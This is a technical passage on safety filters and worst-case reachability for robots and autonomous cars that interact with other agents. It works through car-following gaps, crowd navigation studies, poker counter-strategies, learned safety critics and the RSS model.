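
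For example, suppose a rear car is travelling at 21 m/s and closing at 1 m/s, with a and b both 1.5 m/s², v₀ = 30 m/s and T = 0. At a gap of 20 m it accelerates at 0.96 m/s², but at 6 m it brakes at 0.9 m/s². With this model of the rear driver, Bahati and colleagues obtained a non-empty safe set.

They describe the study as work in progress and warn that any model will sometimes fail to capture what people do, depending on the driver and the circumstances. In the formula, the rear driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks, but a driver looking at a phone does not. Part of the safety in the result therefore comes from assuming that the rear driver tries not to crash.

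### A faster opponent

The worst-case assumption can also leave no safe state when there is only one other agent, because a faster pursuer can eventually close any gap, as in the earlier car chase. For example, a person who starts 10 m away and can run at 2 m/s can catch a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s within 20 s.

Designers of slow robots usually respond by changing the failure set so that a collision counts only if the robot is moving. The robot can then stay safe by stopping before anyone can reach it. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.5 s and 1.1 m to stop from full speed, and the person can run 3 m in that time. If both are treated as points, the robot may drive at full speed only while nobody is inside a circle of 3 m radius centred 1.1 m ahead of it.

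That circle has an area of 28 m². If people were scattered at random with one person per 1,000 m², the circle would be empty 97% of the time and the guarantee would barely slow the robot. At one person per 10 m², it would be empty 6% of the time, so the robot would mostly move very slowly or stand still.

With this change, the proof also no longer rules out real harm. Someone who walks into a parked delivery robot may get a bruise, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may get hit at full speed. The change doesn't help the car between two others either. Braking at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, the ego car needs 10 s to stop, but it uses up the 60 m of room in 6.3 s.

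### Tasks that need other people to make room

A robot can get stuck in a dense crowd even if nobody is hostile to it. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Yet *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a workable path typically exists.

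Trautman and Krause argued that a robot freezes because it does not expect people to make room for it. Another explanation is that uncertainty about each person's path grows until the possible paths cover the whole floor, but they argued that neither prediction nor its uncertainty has much to do with freezing. Suppose two people walk towards the robot with 0.9 m between them, and the robot needs 1.2 m. Even if the robot knew exactly where both would walk if it were not there, it would find no way through, although each person would only have to move over by 15 cm. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives the same reason: a robot that does not anticipate cooperation makes a large detour however good its predictions are.

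*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, the researchers recorded 488 runs in which a robot tried to cross 6 m of floor among five to thirty customers. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

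One of their planners predicted each person's path separately, as if the robot were invisible. Another predicted the paths of the robot and the people together. It multiplied the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

1 − α × exp(−r/(2h²))

Here r is the distance between the two agents, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 1, any combination that puts two agents in the same spot has probability zero. In the likely combinations, both agents move over a little, and the robot then follows its own part of the most likely one.

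Assuming less help from people made the robot less safe. The planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative one in 19% of 108. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the first planner happened to face dense crowds more often. Reweighting its results to the crowd densities the cooperative planner met reduces 63% to about 48%, still well over twice the cooperative planner's rate. Trautman and colleagues explain that the robot expecting no cooperation tried to creep along the walls, which it could not do precisely enough.

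Neither planner came with a worst-case guarantee. The closest to one in the study was a simple planner that drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 m/s and slowed whenever it might not be able to stop in time. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped completely. This was partly because it could not steer around anyone. But a worst-case filter would face the same difficulty, because it cannot assume that anyone will make room either.

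The results for this planner also show that averaging crowd density can hide freezing. The robot waited for the crowd to thin out, so the average density over each run never exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. A plot of completion time against average density therefore has no points for the crowds in which the robot performed worst.

Robots lose performance well before they freeze. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites a threefold loss at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. It gives the example of a robot and a pedestrian who meet at a door wide enough for both. If the robot assumes the pedestrian will not move over, it gives way unnecessarily. If it assumes the pedestrian is as willing to deviate at the door as in open space, it plans to rush the gap. The example is constructed, but it fits what happened in the cafeteria.

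Engineers cannot simply assume cooperation instead. In the tower-building study, Stratton and colleagues found that people in the tight workspace often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the robot's performance suffered. *Frozone* (2020) avoids the assumption by predicting where pedestrians are about to hem the robot in and steering around that area. It aims to make the robot freeze less often in crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, avoiding freezing completely is difficult beyond a certain density without human cooperation.

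### When pessimism is cheap or right

Pessimism reduces performance only slightly when traffic is sparse, as in the aircraft and nearly empty hall examples, or when the ego agent responds quickly. If the follower in the two-car example could brake at 8 m/s² with a delay of only 0.1 s, it would need a gap of 2 m against the same hostile leader. Even the most optimistic assumption about the leader could then shorten the gap by at most 2 m.

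Pessimism is appropriate when the other agent is trying to cause a failure. This happens in competitive robot games and when someone deliberately drives at an autonomous car, as the other driver did in some of Leung and colleagues' tests. Against such an opponent, the policy from the Isaacs equation gives up nothing by preparing for the worst.

### How much performance a little risk buys

Most cases lie in between, and the engineer then wants to know whether a small relaxation recovers much of the lost performance. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) studied this for linear optimisation in *The Price of Robustness*. In their method, the designer chooses a budget Γ and protects the solution against any Γ of the uncertain numbers taking their worst values at once, rather than all of them. If the n uncertain numbers vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance that a constraint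 fails is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With 200 uncertain numbers, a budget of 43 keeps that chance below 1%.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 20 junctions, and at each one there is an independent 10% chance that somebody holds it up for 5 s. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the delays exceed the time reserved for them:

| Delays covered | Time reserved | Chance of arriving late |
|---|---|---|
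| 2 | 10 s | 32% |
| 4 | 20 s | 4.3% |
| 6 | 30 s | 0.24% |
| 20 | 100 s | 0 |

The last 70 s of reserve remove a risk of only 0.24%, assuming that blockages at different junctions are independent. If a football match blocks all 20 junctions at once, a reserve of 30 s is far too short.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) provides evidence from two-player Texas Hold'em, a game with a real opponent. An equilibrium strategy is the poker equivalent of a worst-case policy because it secures the best result any strategy can guarantee, but it takes little advantage of weak opponents. A best response wins as much as possible against a model of one opponent, but it can lose heavily if the model is wrong.

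Johanson and colleagues' compromise, the restricted Nash response, is the solution of a modified game in which the opponent must play as the model predicts with probability p and is otherwise free to choose any strategy. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. They prove that, for every p above 0, no strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the model.

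A short calculation limits that loss. Let v be what an equilibrium strategy secures, v + G what the restricted response wins against the model, and v − ε what it gets against its worst opponent. In the modified game it earns p(v + G) + (1 − p)(v − ε) on average. Since an equilibrium strategy would earn at least v there, it follows that

ε ≤ G × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the possible loss is no larger than the gain. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version on a small poker game and found that the loss rarely reached a tenth of the gain, although it could exceed the gain against opponents who already played almost perfectly.

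Johanson and colleagues built strategies against a weak program called A80 and then played them against eight programs, including A80. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A80 | Average over all eight | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A80 | 1,048 | −148 | −557 |
| Restricted response to A80 | 293 | 46 | −29 |
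| Near-equilibrium | 41 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response won seven times as much from A80 as the near-equilibrium strategy, and never lost more than 29. Johanson and colleagues describe the curve of winnings against possible loss as "highly concave", meaning that the first small increase in possible loss adds the most to winnings. The coin-toss argument already guarantees that the curve cannot bend the other way, and the experiments show how sharply it bends.

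The near-equilibrium strategy, however, did better than the restricted response on average across all eight opponents. Suppose the opponent is A80 with probability q and otherwise one of the other seven, chosen at random. The results then favour the near-equilibrium strategy if q is below about 16%, the restricted response between 16% and 30%, and the best response above 30%. An engineer's assumptions about the other agent should likewise depend on how likely each type of agent is.

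*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), which builds on restricted responses, measures the loss from caution as the most anyone could win against the actual opponent minus the value of the game. An engineer can measure a robot's loss similarly, by comparing the worst-case policy's completion time with the shortest time possible around the people the robot actually meets. The risks are harder to compare because a collision with a pedestrian is irreversible, unlike a lost bet, which a poker player can win back over the next thousand hands.

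### A break-even probability

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a single decision. Suppose an ego car can yield at a junction, which costs 4 s, or drive on. If the other driver is hostile, driving on causes a collision, which the designer values at 40,000 s of lost time, about 11 hours. Write q for the probability that the other driver is hostile. Driving on has an expected cost of 40,000q seconds, so yielding pays if

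q > 4/40,000 = 1/10,000

If yielding would take 40 s because the traffic is continuous, the break-even point rises to 1 in 1,000. Pessimism is therefore worst in crowds, where caution causes longer delays even though hostility may be no more likely.

The value placed on the collision matters just as much. A loss of eleven hours might be reasonable for a dented bumper. If the collision kills someone with 40 years left to live, and the designer counts only those years, the loss is about 1.3 billion seconds and yielding is worthwhile whenever q exceeds about 1 in 316 million. The engineer also has to know q. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a hostile driver, and showing that it is below 1 in 316 million takes almost a billion.

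Many people object to the whole calculation because it weighs pedestrians' injuries against passengers' saved time. Saving four seconds for a million passengers does not compensate the family of one person who dies. The calculation also requires a probability that nobody can measure well, and that difficulty was a main reason for using worst-case analysis.

The usual reply is that every design implies a trade-off between safety and performance, even if the designer refuses to state one. Even the 18.3 m gap does not protect against a leader that crashes and stops instantly. Caution can also cause harm, as it did when the cafeteria robot kept to the walls.

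This reply does not address the unfairness to pedestrians. An engineer concerned about this can set the highest acceptable failure rate for each group of people exposed to the risk, then look for the fastest policy that stays below those limits. But the chosen limits still imply a trade-off between delay and collisions. Rejecting a policy that would save 0.1 s per encounter but cause one more collision per million encounters means treating that collision as worse than 100,000 s of total delay.

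## Recovering performance without weakening the guarantee

Before accepting any extra risk of collision, an engineer can look for delays that add nothing to safety. A filter may brake harder than the proof requires, the policy that drives the car may keep choosing actions the filter has to reject, and the computed safe set may be smaller than the true one. Fixing these problems does not weaken the guarantee, because the analysis still assumes that the other agent will try to cause a crash.

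### Switching and optimising filters

In the two-car example, a follower 20 m behind the leader cannot hold its speed for another 0.1 s, because V would fall to −0.3 m if the leader braked fully. A switching filter responds with the fallback policy, which brakes at the full 6 m/s². An optimising filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the intended one. At every step it solves this problem, where u_task is the intended action:

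minimise ‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0

If u_task satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter chooses the action nearest to u_task that keeps V at zero or above after the other agent's worst reply. For the follower, this means braking at about 1.0 m/s². If the leader never brakes, one step of this milder braking slows the follower by only 0.1 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for one step of the fallback policy.

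Both filters keep the guarantee because they execute only actions whose worst-case next state is still in the safe set. The optimising filter always finds a solution from any state in the safe set because the fallback action satisfies its constraint.

A switching filter can also make the ride jerky. After one step of full braking behind a leader that holds its speed, V rises from 1.7 m to 3.7 m, so the filter returns control to the task policy, which chooses the intended actions. If the task policy speeds up to close the gap, the filter soon brakes fully again, a pattern engineers call chattering.

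The optimising filter, on the other hand, uses up all the spare margin. If the leader does brake, the milder action leaves V at zero, whereas full braking would have left it at 1.7 m. If V is exact, the follower doesn't need the extra 1.7 m. But if V is half a metre too high, the milder action can end in a collision that full braking would have prevented.

### The lane-swapping experiments

Leung and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on their full-size test car. In most runs a person drove a virtual second car with a joystick, and the test car received its exact position. In others the second car was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model, which the test car had to track with laser sensors. The cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, like cars joining and leaving a motorway. The researchers scaled the average speed down from about 28 m/s to 8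 m/s. Runs with the model car averaged 4 m/s, close to the model's top speed.

A planner updated the test car's intended path about three times a second. A tracking controller then chose the steering and the driving or braking force 100 times a second, weighing distance from the path against abrupt changes. While V was above 0.05, or 5 cm of guaranteed separation, the controller simply followed the path. At or below that value it also had to satisfy

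min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0

so that V would not fall, whatever the other driver did. This usually leaves a range of acceptable actions, and the controller could pick the one that best followed the path.

To solve the problem in a hundredth of a second, Leung and colleagues replaced the constraint with a linear approximation. They also let the controller violate this constraint at a high penalty, so that a solution always existed. The proof doesn't cover either change.

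The optimising controller was compared with one that only followed the path and with a switching filter that used the same V. When the human driver swerved carelessly into the test car's path, the path-following controller did not react. The switching filter swerved far outside the lane, while the optimising controller braked and swerved less.

The researchers measured safety by how far and for how long V fell below zero. They defined efficiency as 1 minus the average acceleration in g, so it measured comfort and control effort rather than travel time. Over repeated runs, the optimising controller was almost as safe as the switching filter and almost as efficient as the path-following controller.

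The switching filter was still slightly safer, which would not be expected if V were exact. V fell below zero with all three controllers, mainly because the steering model was inaccurate. A value of −0.3 means that the outlines of the two cars would overlap by 30 cm if both drivers played perfectly from then on. The experiment therefore compares the filters under an inaccurate V, when the extra margin from a hard swerve is somewhat useful.

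In some of the faster runs, even the optimising controller left the lane completely. Leung and colleagues then simulated a wall along the road and tried two ways of avoiding it. With a second safety value function for the wall, the car reacted at the last moment and braked almost to a stop. When they instead limited the car's sideways position along the whole planned path, the car steered back smoothly. Planning ahead does not reduce safety here because a wall does not move.

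The same shortcut failed when applied to the other car. In a simulation, the controller planned as if the other car would continue straight ahead, but that car curved towards the controller's own car and they collided.

### A planner that takes the filter into account

An optimising filter reduces the size of each correction, but the planner can also avoid situations that need one. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, simulated a car weaving through 100 others on a motorway. They tested two planners. The first was rewarded for speed, keeping to the left lane and avoiding crashes. The second planner's reward also included the lowest V among the surrounding cars. They ran each combination of planner and filter 20 times, for 30 s each.

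| Planner's reward includes V | Filter | Time steps with intervention | Mean acceleration | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Switching | 51.7% | 5.9 m/s² | 21.1 m/s |
| No | Optimising | 63.2% | 3.5 m/s² | 21.0 m/s |
| Yes | Switching | 9.5% | 1.3 m/s² | 21.9 m/s |
| Yes | Optimising | 18.1% | 1.2 m/s² | 22.0 m/s |

The optimising filter intervened more often, but the car accelerated and braked less overall, so an engineer who counted only interventions would have chosen the wrong filter.

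Changing the planner made more difference than changing the filter. With either filter, the planner with V in its reward needed far fewer interventions and drove slightly faster. In all four combinations of planner and filter, the car was at least 3 s from a collision in at least 99.6% of samples, assuming that both cars kept their speed. With no filter and no V in the reward, the car averaged 28.1 m/s but met this standard only half the time.

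These results do not test the worst-case guarantee, because the other cars followed ordinary traffic models. Wang and colleagues also computed V separately for each pair of cars. Their optimising filter can impose a constraint for each dangerous neighbour, but, as in the lorry example, there may be no action that satisfies them all.

### Filtering with a learned critic

The filters so far need the equations of motion to predict the next state. For a walking robot, an engineer may have a simulator but no equations simple enough to use at runtime. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, solve this with a critic, a function that rates an action in a given state. Their critic takes as input the state x, the ego agent's action u and the other agent's action d:

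Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

Q is thus the margin the ego agent can still guarantee after both actions. The filter picks the action closest to u_task that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β × V(x)

where β is the fraction of V that has to remain after one step. (The paper also allows a more general function of V on the right-hand side.) Oh and colleagues call this a robust Q-CBF, short for control barrier function. The filter does not need f at runtime because the critic already contains the result of the next step.

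The fallback action always satisfies this constraint, so the guarantee covers all of the largest safe set. As in the two-car example, a β close to 1 makes the filter act earlier and more gently but lengthens the gap in ordinary driving. Every setting of β is safe, but the engineer should still tune it as part of the trade-off.

Oh and colleagues first tested the method on an inverted pendulum that has to stay within 60° of upright while a limited force disturbs it. They compared the learned safe set with the exact one, computed on a grid, and with two sets based on barrier functions. The learned set nearly matched the exact one. One barrier function was derived by hand and is valid for this pendulum, but it shows how conservative a hand-derived guarantee can be. When the pendulum is upright, this function allows it to turn at no more than about 1 radian per second, although their equations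 of motion imply that the motor can still stop it in time at about 3 radians per second, even against the worst force.

They then simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push its body at any point and in any direction with up to 50 N. A trial counted as a failure if any corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the Q-CBF. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot hardly moved forward.

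With an exact V, both filters would have stayed safe from any starting state in the safe set. Oh and colleagues explain that the switching filter acts at the last moment, which leaves no time to make up for an error in the learned V. The Q-CBF starts correcting earlier.

However, the test favoured the Q-CBF. Its filter predicts the worst push with a neural network, to avoid searching through every possible push at runtime, and Oh and colleagues used the same network to generate the pushes in the trials. A differently trained adversary might have exposed weaknesses that this one did not. Even against the same adversary, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

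### Training the task policy with the filter in place

A filter can only correct the actions it receives. Suppose designers train a follower to keep a 15 m gap and add a filter afterwards. The follower then keeps closing in, and the filter keeps pushing it back. If they train it with the filter in place, it can learn that 20.3 m is the shortest gap at which the filter does not intervene. Both followers have the same guarantee, but the one trained with the filter drives more smoothly.

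For a single agent, this training need not reduce the best achievable performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh and three co-authors, 2026) proves this, according to *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The proof applies to a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if the next state stays in the safe set whatever the other agent does. The optimal safe policy takes only safe actions, so a perfect filter never changes that policy's actions.

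Wu and colleagues extended the result to two opponents in a zero-sum game. They proved that if both players have perfect filters, start in their safe sets and use only safe actions, a Nash equilibrium of the game with filters is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

To prove this, suppose one player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter would leave every action of that policy unchanged, so the player would gain the same amount by switching to it in the filtered game. This contradicts the assumption that the filtered game was in equilibrium.

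The theorem compares safe policies only with one another, so it does not reduce the performance lost to the worst-case assumption itself. A perfect filter still rejects the 15 m gap, even if no leader on that road ever brakes harder than 6 m/s². The theorem also does not cover an opponent that takes unsafe actions.

#### The touchdown games

Wu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster counts as the cause of the collision.

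They first trained a filter, a Q-CBF, against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, with no reward for winning. They then trained the task policy to win while the filter corrected its actions. In 35% of the parallel simulations, the task policy played against earlier versions of the policies so that it would not adapt to just one opponent. They used the same filter when the robots competed.

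For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained policies with four methods that teach a robot both to win and to stay safe. One ends the training run at the first violation (early termination), another subtracts a penalty, and the other two limit the expected number of violations. They tested each policy as trained and again with the filter added only for the competition. They also ran an attack and defence version, in which one robot has to reach a line before time runs out and the other has to stop it. The table gives the results for the filter-trained policy and two of the four other methods.

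| Policy | Wins, race | Safe games, race | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian (limits violations) | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

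In the race, adding the filter after training raised the safe rates of the four methods by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, sometimes for the worse. The filter did more harm in attack and defence, where the early-termination policy's win rate fell by 22.1 points and the policy was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them too often for their tactics to work.

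Training with the filter also left more of the training for tactics, because the filter stopped the robot from falling or leaving the field. Feints and sudden turns appeared earlier than with the other methods.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the opponent that did best against each policy. Against the filter-trained policy, the strongest opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games, compared with 54% to 75% for the other policies. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the policy performed reasonably well against players outside the theorem's conditions. But the opponents came from a fixed pool, and one trained to beat this policy might do better.

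The researchers then tested the policies on real robots, which played attack and defence against a person for ten rounds in each role. In attack, the filter-trained robot scored seven times and stayed safe in eight rounds, while the early-termination robot scored five times and stayed safe in six. In defence, the filter-trained robot held the person off seven times and stayed safe in nine rounds, while the early-termination robot held the person off six times and stayed safe in eight. Ten rounds per role are too few for differences this small to settle much. If two robots each had a 60% chance of success per round, a robot chosen in advance would still beat the other by at least two successes in ten rounds about a quarter of the time. The person ran faster on average against the filter-trained robot, so its rounds were probably not easier.

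Another robot, trained with constrained policy optimisation, was safe in all ten defensive rounds but never stopped the person from scoring. It avoided violations by walking passively across the field. A high safe rate is therefore not very informative unless the robot also performs its task.

### Making the computed safe set more accurate

The filter and the task policy both depend on V, so an engineer wants to remove unnecessary caution from the calculation without making V too high anywhere.

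Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, do this with a proof. For linear equations of motion, the Hopf formula gives V at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, so no grid is needed. Other researchers have used it with thousands of state variables. Real vehicles are not linear, so Sharpless and colleagues write the true motion as a linear model plus an error:

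f(x, u, d) = ℓ(x, u, d) + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ δ

The method finds an upper limit δ on the error e over all states from which the system could reach the failure set. It then lets a hostile player, working with the other agent, choose any e within that limit. If the ego agent can avoid failure against both, it can also avoid failure in the real system, because the real error is one of that player's choices. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on V at a chosen final time.

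How much caution this adds depends on how well the linear model fits. For example, a car driving at 10 m/s at an angle θ to its lane moves sideways at 10 sin θ m/s, which a linear model might approximate as 10θ. For angles up to 0.2 radians (11°), the error is at most 0.013 m/s, or 4 cm over 3 s. For angles up to 1 radian (57°), it reaches 1.6 m/s, or 4.8 m over 3 s, which is more than a lane's width. The method therefore works best when the vehicle's motion stays close to the linear model. Sharpless and colleagues demonstrated it on a pursuit game with five vehicles and 15 state variables, far too many for a grid.

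#### ConDR's one-sided training

Neural networks can handle nonlinear motion directly, but their errors can go either way. DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation for V and penalises errors in both directions equally. Overstating V may cause a crash, however, whereas understating it only causes unnecessary caution. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, changed the training accordingly. They write τ for the time covered and measure the error in the equation as

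r = ∂V/∂τ − max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

If r is never positive and V starts at g and never exceeds it, V cannot be higher than the true value. Givens and colleagues build the condition on g into the network. They penalize max(0, r + ε), which pushes r to −ε or below, so that small training errors still leave it negative. They prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem is at most ε × τ below the true V. In their aircraft tests, this gap was at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

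A network could also satisfy these conditions by labeling every state unsafe, so the training includes a term that rules this out. When Givens and colleagues removed the extra terms and the margin, leaving only the one-sided penalty, the network labeled every state unsafe. The filter then constantly overrode the pilot with meaningless commands, and the aircraft crashed in 35% of runs, about twice as often as one with no filter.

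In tests of the full method, ConDR, on the two-aircraft pursuit game, every run started from a state that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. Against a pursuer that always turned towards the ego aircraft, the DeepReach filter had collisions in 4.6% of runs and ConDR had none, though both intervened in about 5.5% of time steps.

Any filter misses fewer dangerous states if it labels more states unsafe, so Givens and colleagues adjusted each method's threshold until it missed no more than a fixed share of the truly unsafe states. With that share set at 1%, ConDR's unsafe set filled 8.82% of the state space in the three-variable version of the game, and DeepReach's filled 9.00%. In the six-variable version, the figures were 7.63% for ConDR and 7.60% for DeepReach. ConDR's set was therefore slightly smaller in the three-variable version but not in the six-variable one, although Givens and colleagues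 claim smaller sets in their abstract without this qualification. ConDR had a clearer advantage in closed-loop runs at the original thresholds. In the three-variable game, DeepReach could also reach zero collisions with a stricter threshold, but it then intervened at least 60% more often than ConDR.

### What a learned filter does not inherit

A learned filter only approximates the worst-case solution, so the solution's safety proof does not apply to it. In the six-variable game, ConDR still had collisions in 2.1% of runs against the simple pursuer and in 7.8% against a trained one, all from states confirmed as safe. An exact V would have prevented these collisions. In the touchdown race, the filter-trained policy also violated a safety rule in one game out of ten, although a perfect filter would have kept it safe in every game.

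Oh and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation prevents them from relying directly on the exact theory, and they point to statistical tests after training as a partial replacement. Until a learned filter passes such a test, its record in simulation is evidence only about the opponents it has met and does not guarantee safety against all opponents in the assumed action set. For problems with up to about five state variables, a grid with an added margin for numerical error is therefore still the safer basis for certification. For larger problems, a linear envelope can keep the proof, but the engineer may have to accept a smaller safe set than a neural network would give.

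## Limiting the actions the other agent is assumed to take

Better filters and more accurate calculations do not change which actions the other agent is assumed to be able to take. Even with an exact V, the follower in the two-car example needs a gap of 18.3 m at 20 m/s, because the leader may still brake at 8 m/s². To shorten the gap further, the engineer has to remove actions from the assumed set. The safety guarantee then becomes conditional, meaning that it holds only while the other agent keeps to the remaining actions.

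### Exposed states

Removing some of the other agent's actions can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. If a state is safe under the full set of actions D, the ego agent has a policy that avoids failure against every sequence of actions from D. Every sequence from a smaller set D′ is also a sequence from D, so the same policy works against D′ and the state is still safe. The Isaacs equation leads to the same result, since a minimum over fewer actions cannot be lower.

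A state is exposed if it is safe under D′ but not under D. If D′ limits the leader's braking to 6 m/s², the exposed states at 20 m/s are the gaps from 10 m up to 18.3 m. V is negative in these states under the full set D, so the leader can force a collision through physically possible braking, and no fallback policy can guarantee that the collision is avoided.

How bad a broken assumption is depends on where in that range the follower is:

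| Gap | Hardest leader braking the follower can survive | Closing speed if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.0 m/s² | 7.2 m/s |
| 13 m | 6.6 m/s² | 8.0 m/s |
| 15 m | 7.1 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |
| 17 m | 7.6 m/s² | 4.0 m/s |

The worst gap is 13 m, because the follower then arrives just as the leader stops, whereas from a shorter gap it hits a leader that is still moving. Even where the fallback policy cannot prevent the collision, it slows the impact. From 15 m, the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of 6.3 m/s under full braking, compared with 15.5 m/s if it never brakes.

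A broken assumption matters only while the ego agent is in an exposed state, so the engineer should record how much time the agent spends in such states. This can be nearly all of its time. For example, a follower designed to minimize travel time will settle as close to 10 m as its filter allows and stay there for the whole journey.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that driving would be impossible for anyone who had to allow for the extreme worst case. The paper came from Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It argues that human drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave.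 Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses such assumptions as formulas.

For a car following another in the same direction, the required gap is

d = max{ 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B) }

Here v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, ρ is the follower's response time, and a is the most the follower may accelerate during that time. After the response time, the follower brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the follower assumes the leader will brake. In the proof, b is smaller than B, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

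Take both cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 40.4 m

With B = 6 m/s² the gap is 32.0 m. Both figures exceed the 18.3 m of the worst-case analysis, although RSS is meant to be less pessimistic. The gaps are longer because RSS assumes that the follower brakes at 4 m/s² rather than 6 m/s², which adds 16.7 m, and that it may speed up during the response time, which adds another 5.4 m.

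This caution about the follower can make up for optimism about the leader. If the follower keeps 32.0 m and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² after all, a follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits the stationary leader at 8.2 m/s. If the follower instead uses its full 6 m/s² after the response time, it stops with 10 m to spare. A collision would then require the leader to brake at more than 13 m/s², which is beyond ordinary tyres. An engineer should check for exposed states using the ego car's real braking ability, because a gap shorter than the formula requires may still be physically safe.

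Once the gap falls below d, the follower may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is long enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits a leader that never brakes harder than B. The car starts with a sufficient gap, and whenever the gap becomes too short, the car either restores it or comes to a stop without colliding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, to check the rule's safety for motion along a lane.

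RSS treats sideways motion in a similar way. Each of two neighbouring cars may drift towards the other during the response time, but must then steer back until its sideways speed is zero. If both start with no sideways speed, the response time ρ is 0.5 s and both sideways acceleration limits are 1 m/s², they need 0.5 m between them, plus a small allowance for normal wobble. Without the duty to steer back, no distance would be enough, because a neighbour could keep moving closer.

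#### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very large B is seldom wrong but leads to extremely defensive driving. If B is infinite, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 m. If B is too small, leaders will exceed it and the proof no longer holds. The researchers want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

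Such values can be estimated from traffic data. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites one study that calibrated the model for car-following with recordings of everyday driving. However, such recordings are a weak basis for a limit that hardly anyone should exceed. Suppose an engineer records the hardest braking in each of 50,000 encounters and sets B to the highest value. If encounters are independent and alike, the next one is as likely as any other to contain the hardest braking of all 50,001. The chance that the next leader exceeds B is therefore 1 in 50,001, and a fleet with a million encounters a day would meet about 20 such leaders in that time. Most of them would do no harm, because harm also requires the ego car to be in an exposed state at that moment.

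### Standards and regulations in 2026

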